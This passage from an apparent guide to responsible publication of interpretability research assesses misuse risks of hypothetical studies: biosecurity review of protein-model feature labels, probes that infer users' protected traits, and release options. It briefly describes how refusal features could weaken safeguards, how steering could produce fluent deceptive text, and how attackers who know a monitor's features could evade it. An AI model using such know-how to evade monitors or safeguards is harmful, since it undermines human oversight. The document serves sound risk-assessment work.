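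Label collections can be large. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes an SAE for a protein model with 6 billion parameters. The SAE turns the 2,560 numbers at each position in a protein into 16,384 features, of which 64 are active at a time. Agents running on GPT-5 described every feature and sorted the features into 14 categories. They assigned 2,984 features to places where other molecules bind and 1,189 to catalytic function.

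Misusing such a collection would require training in biology and access to a laboratory. A person with both can already run the public model and search the public databases that much of this knowledge comes from. That makes successful misuse unlikely. But the worst outcome would be far more serious than anything in study A and more serious than most outcomes in B or D, so the assessment can't rest on low likelihood alone.

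Recent interpretability papers on biological models discuss misuse risk seriously, if briefly. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a four-sentence responsible use statement. It rates the risk of direct misuse as low because the study analysed public data, designed no new sequences and found only well-known patterns. It adds that more efficient automatic labelling could help somebody find harmful features in other models, and reports that a search of the study's own feature descriptions found no concepts related to disease-causing organisms. This is one of the better statements in the field because it gives reasons, a possible harm and a check.

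*VFUSE* (2026) treats protein design as a dual-use capability, since a model that designs useful proteins could also help to design dangerous ones. It proposes using SAEs for defence. Existing screening tools can flag a suspicious design once it is finished, but they can't identify which structural features triggered the flag or intervene while the model is still designing. Interpretable features might make both possible.

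Other papers differ on how useful the features are. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library for adapting and running genome models, presents its SAE tool as an initial step, not a validated tool for biological discovery. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025), a review, predicts that features linked to desirable properties could soon guide the engineering of better proteins. If the review is right, the benefits will grow, but the same features could also guide an engineer with bad intentions. Authors would then no longer be able to argue that features only describe what a model has learned.

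Study C should therefore review its labels before release. The collection is small enough to read every label, so the review needn't rely on a keyword search. At one minute per label, 16,384 labels would take one person about 273 hours, or seven working weeks, and several people could share the work. At least one reviewer should be a biosecurity specialist, because an interpretability researcher may not recognise sensitive content.

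If the biological model generates sequences, the authors shouldn't test a worrying feature by steering the model with it, because a successful test would itself produce hazardous information. Withholding the feature and asking the specialist is safer.

Study C is low risk if the features describe well-known biology and a specialist has reviewed them. Until that review, the researchers can't say whether the study is low risk. It would not be low risk if a feature revealed something hazardous that was not already in the public literature.

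> Badly written: "Our features are intended to advance scientific discovery and medicine."

> This statement is well written: "We trained an SAE on a public protein model and generated no new sequences. A biosecurity specialist from outside our team read all feature labels and found nothing hazardous beyond published knowledge. Automatic labels can be wrong, so this review may have missed something. Our judgement covers this model only, and anyone who applies our method to a more capable model should repeat the review."

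### Study D: a probe for users' age, sex and beliefs

In study D, a company that hosts an open-weight chat model gives researchers 10,000 conversations, along with the age, sex and political views that users reported in a survey. The researchers train and publish a probe for each trait.

Those who run the model are best able to use the probes, because a probe needs the model's activations. For a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe that separates two groups consists of 4,097 numbers. A company running the model could apply it to every conversation in real time, with almost no extra computation and without users noticing.

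Whether this gives the company anything new depends on how accurate the probes are and on what it could learn from the text alone. Published scores vary widely.

| Work | Text | Trait | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg's re-analysis of probes from 2024 | Synthetic conversations | Age, gender, education, socioeconomic status | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| *It's How You Ask* | Messages with a name at the end, Llama-3.2-3B | Gender of the name | 0.72 accuracy |
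| Neplenbroek and colleagues | Real conversations, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B | Several traits, all groups | F1 of about 40 out of 100 at best |
| Neplenbroek and colleagues | The same, with two groups of equal size | Several traits | F1 of about 70 out of 100 at best |

The high scores come from conversations that a language model wrote. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined them by asking how well simple features of the text predict the same trait. He calls this the floor, and the best score that anyone could get from the full input the ceiling. The useful number is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

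U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For gender, the probe scored 0.94 and the text alone scored 0.92. If a perfect score were possible, that 0.02 gain would close only a quarter of the 0.08 gap between the text-only score and a perfect one. For age, both scored 0.98, and for education the text alone did slightly better (0.97 against 0.96). Anyone who could read these conversations could have inferred the traits about as well without the model's activations.

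*It's How You Ask* (2026) also shows that a probe's accuracy depends heavily on what it has to detect. On 2,068 samples, its probes distinguished two dialects, which affect the whole text, with 98.8% accuracy. They identified the gender of the name at the end of the message, a single clue, with only 71.7% accuracy.

Inferring traits from real conversations is harder still. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, used two collections of chatbot conversations with volunteers who reported their own traits. Their probes did slightly better than guessing in some of the later layers. They also gave 7,481 of the conversations to Kimi K2.6, a much stronger model, and asked it to infer the traits directly. For age it scored 50.5, while always choosing the largest age group would have scored 52.8. It did better than always choosing the largest group only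 for gender (58.6 against 49.8) and English proficiency (70.4 against 58.9).

Some other results are less comforting. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that two language models could reliably identify people's politics from forum posts, even when the posts weren't explicitly political. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), participants mostly considered the chatbots' descriptions of their personality and political views accurate, though the chatbots often declined to guess at politics. People may be too generous in judging descriptions of themselves, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with survey answers. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested only one conversation at a time, and a company with a year of somebody's conversations might do much better.

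This suggests that probes add little to what a company can already infer from text. Privacy researchers worry most about someone who has the activations but not the text, for example because a service stores activations believing they are anonymous. That person could then use a published probe to read traits directly from the activations.

#### Why low accuracy is not reassuring

An inaccurate probe can do a lot of damage. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 users hold a belief their government punishes, and that a probe correctly classifies 70% of the people who hold it and 70% of those who don't. It flags 350 of the 500 believers and 2,850 of the 9,500 others, so almost nine in ten of the people it flags don't hold the belief. In a country where the police act on such lists, most of the people harmed would be wrongly flagged. Even in a democracy, political campaigns could use the probes to target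 voters who never revealed their views.

Users can benefit too. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) cites an argument that people have an ethical claim to see what a model infers about them, since they may want to know or correct it. The researchers asked a model to write a biographical summary of a user who had mentioned, for example, lifting weights at the gym, and traced where its guesses about the user's gender or religion came from. A chatbot could let users see such guesses and switch them off.

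This kind of research can also correct fears about discrimination. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that where the models' salary advice differed significantly between the most distinct groups, the average difference was about $342, while advice in individual conversations differed by up to $20,000. The topic of a conversation predicted the advice much better than the user's identity did. Readers can learn this from the scores without a published probe.

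The NeurIPS rule that surveillance "should not be used to predict protected categories" is directly relevant to study D. The volunteers in Neplenbroek and colleagues' data knew they were taking part in research and chose to report their traits. Running a trained probe over a commercial service's logs is much closer to surveillance, even if the service's terms allow it. Under the NeurIPS code, researchers should also consult local law before analysing bulk surveillance data.

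Study D is therefore not low risk as described, mainly because the team releases working probes for protected traits. It would be low risk if the users had agreed to have these traits inferred for research and the team published only average scores. The original release would be unacceptable even with less accurate probes, and more accurate ones would make it worse.

> Badly written: "We removed all names, so the data contain no personal information."

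The probe exists to infer personal information that the users left out, so removing their names misses the point. A well-written statement for the revised study might read:

> "Volunteers agreed to let us predict their age, sex and political views from their conversations. We report average scores for groups of at least 100 people, and compare them with those of a classifier that uses only the text. We do not release conversations, activations or trained probes, because others could use them to profile people without their consent. Wrong predictions could also harm people, and nobody should use this method to make decisions about individuals."

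### Release options and what they cost

Authors usually have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They can omit some operational details, give access on request, or warn the developer before publishing.

Full release suits study A because it lets anyone check the result, including people without connections to well-known laboratories. NeurIPS requires enough information to reproduce the results of any submission, so authors need a reason to withhold anything. However, a release cannot be undone if the authors later discover a problem.

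Withholding part of a study works best when that part would be hard to rebuild. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) studied diffusion language models, which refine all the words of a text together over many steps instead of writing from left to right. They found that a text's topic, tone and style become fixed at different steps, and that steering hardest at those steps damages the writing less. They acknowledge that someone with access to a model's internals could use this to produce biased or deceptive text that still reads well, so they release no models, data or steering tools for harmful attributes.

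This omission offers limited protection. Zhou and colleagues steered attributes such as positive tone and sports topics, so they did not need a tool for deception. An attacker would have to collect examples of deceptive and honest text, train or obtain an SAE, and follow the method in the paper. That takes some skill, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the danger in their statement, but they have published the important idea. At equal control over the content, their method produced more fluent text than constant steering in 84% of comparisons, and fluent manipulation is harder to notice.

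Khan and colleagues promise to release their code "contingent on safety review", which is unusual and sensible for work on refusals. The promise would be more informative if it named a reviewer, a standard for passing or a date. The review also comes after the paper, which already contains the formulas for finding features that respond to a weak push. Anyone comfortable with linear algebra could program them in an afternoon, using SAEs others have published. Withholding the code therefore mainly affects people who can run a script but not write one. A tool for those people could increase the number of attempts in study B, so even this limited protection may be worth having.

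Access on request would suit the conversations in study D, if the volunteers agreed to it, and possibly a few features in study C. For models with a high risk of misuse, NeurIPS recommends controlled release, for example by requiring users to accept a code of conduct. Access on request means that someone has to read applications, check identities and answer e-mails for years, which is hard for a doctoral student who will soon change jobs. Applicants from famous universities will tend to get access more easily than equally honest people elsewhere. Once an approved user has the file, only a signed agreement stops her from passing it on. Universities and funders could run such a service better than individual authors.

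Notifying a developer before publication takes time and sometimes reduces a study's independence, because the developer may ask for changes that protect its reputation more than its users. Prior notice is worthwhile when the developer can fix the problem. Nobody can fix GPT-2 small's handling of names, and nobody needs to, so there is no reason to give notice in that case.

Barez and colleagues advise researchers to weigh the harm of publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour and to withhold them when the harm warrants it, but give no test for when it does. One of their examples is a monitor that checks certain SAE features for signs of danger. Attackers who learn which features it checks can look for inputs that don't activate those features. That is a good reason to withhold the feature list for a monitor in use, but not much of a reason to hide the existence of such monitors.

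They also place much of the responsibility on developers, who should combine several independent safeguards and test them against attackers who know exactly how they work. This seems right, because a safeguard that one paper about a refusal feature can defeat was already weak. But developers don't always follow this advice, so authors have to judge the safeguards that exist. Studies A to D give no reason to restrict interpretability research as a whole, since each team could publish its main finding and withhold at most a file or part of the code.

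### When to assess a study again

A wrong finding can become dangerous long after publication if somebody starts to rely on it. Barez and colleagues describe an explanation, published in 2023, of how small networks learn a type of algebra. A second team showed in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed a new one, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. This did no harm, because nobody was using the explanation to decide whether a model was safe. If a company had approved a model based on a similar explanation, it would have needed to know that the explanation was incomplete.

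Authors can't watch for these events indefinitely, but they can date their risk statement, keep a working contact address next to the files, and reassess the risk when they hear of one.

| Event | Studies it affects most | What to reassess |
|---|---|---|
| The authors plan to release a new file, such as activations, a probe or an SAE | All | Whether others could recover private text from it or steer a model with it |
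| The authors add data from real people | A, D | What those people agreed to, and whether averages would be enough |
| Someone turns the finding into a tool that needs no expertise | B, D | How many more people might now try to misuse it |
| A much more capable open-weight model appears, and the method works on it | B, C | How much harm a successful misuse could do |
| Developers introduce safeguards that survive fine-tuning | B | Whether the finding is now the easiest way around them |
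| The finding works on a closed model that people are using | B | Whom to warn, and what to withhold until they have fixed it |
| A specialist finds a hazardous feature, or a label turns out to be wrong | C | Whether to withdraw the feature and review similar ones |
| Someone shows that probes work much better on longer histories | D | Whether published probes or stored activations expose more than expected |
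| A company uses the finding to monitor or approve a model | All | Whether the evidence is strong enough for that purpose |
| Later research contradicts the finding | All | Who relies on it, and how to tell them |
| A participant withdraws consent, or the law or a licence changes | C, D | Which files to remove or replace |
| Someone reports actual misuse | All | Whether the original assumptions about attackers were wrong |
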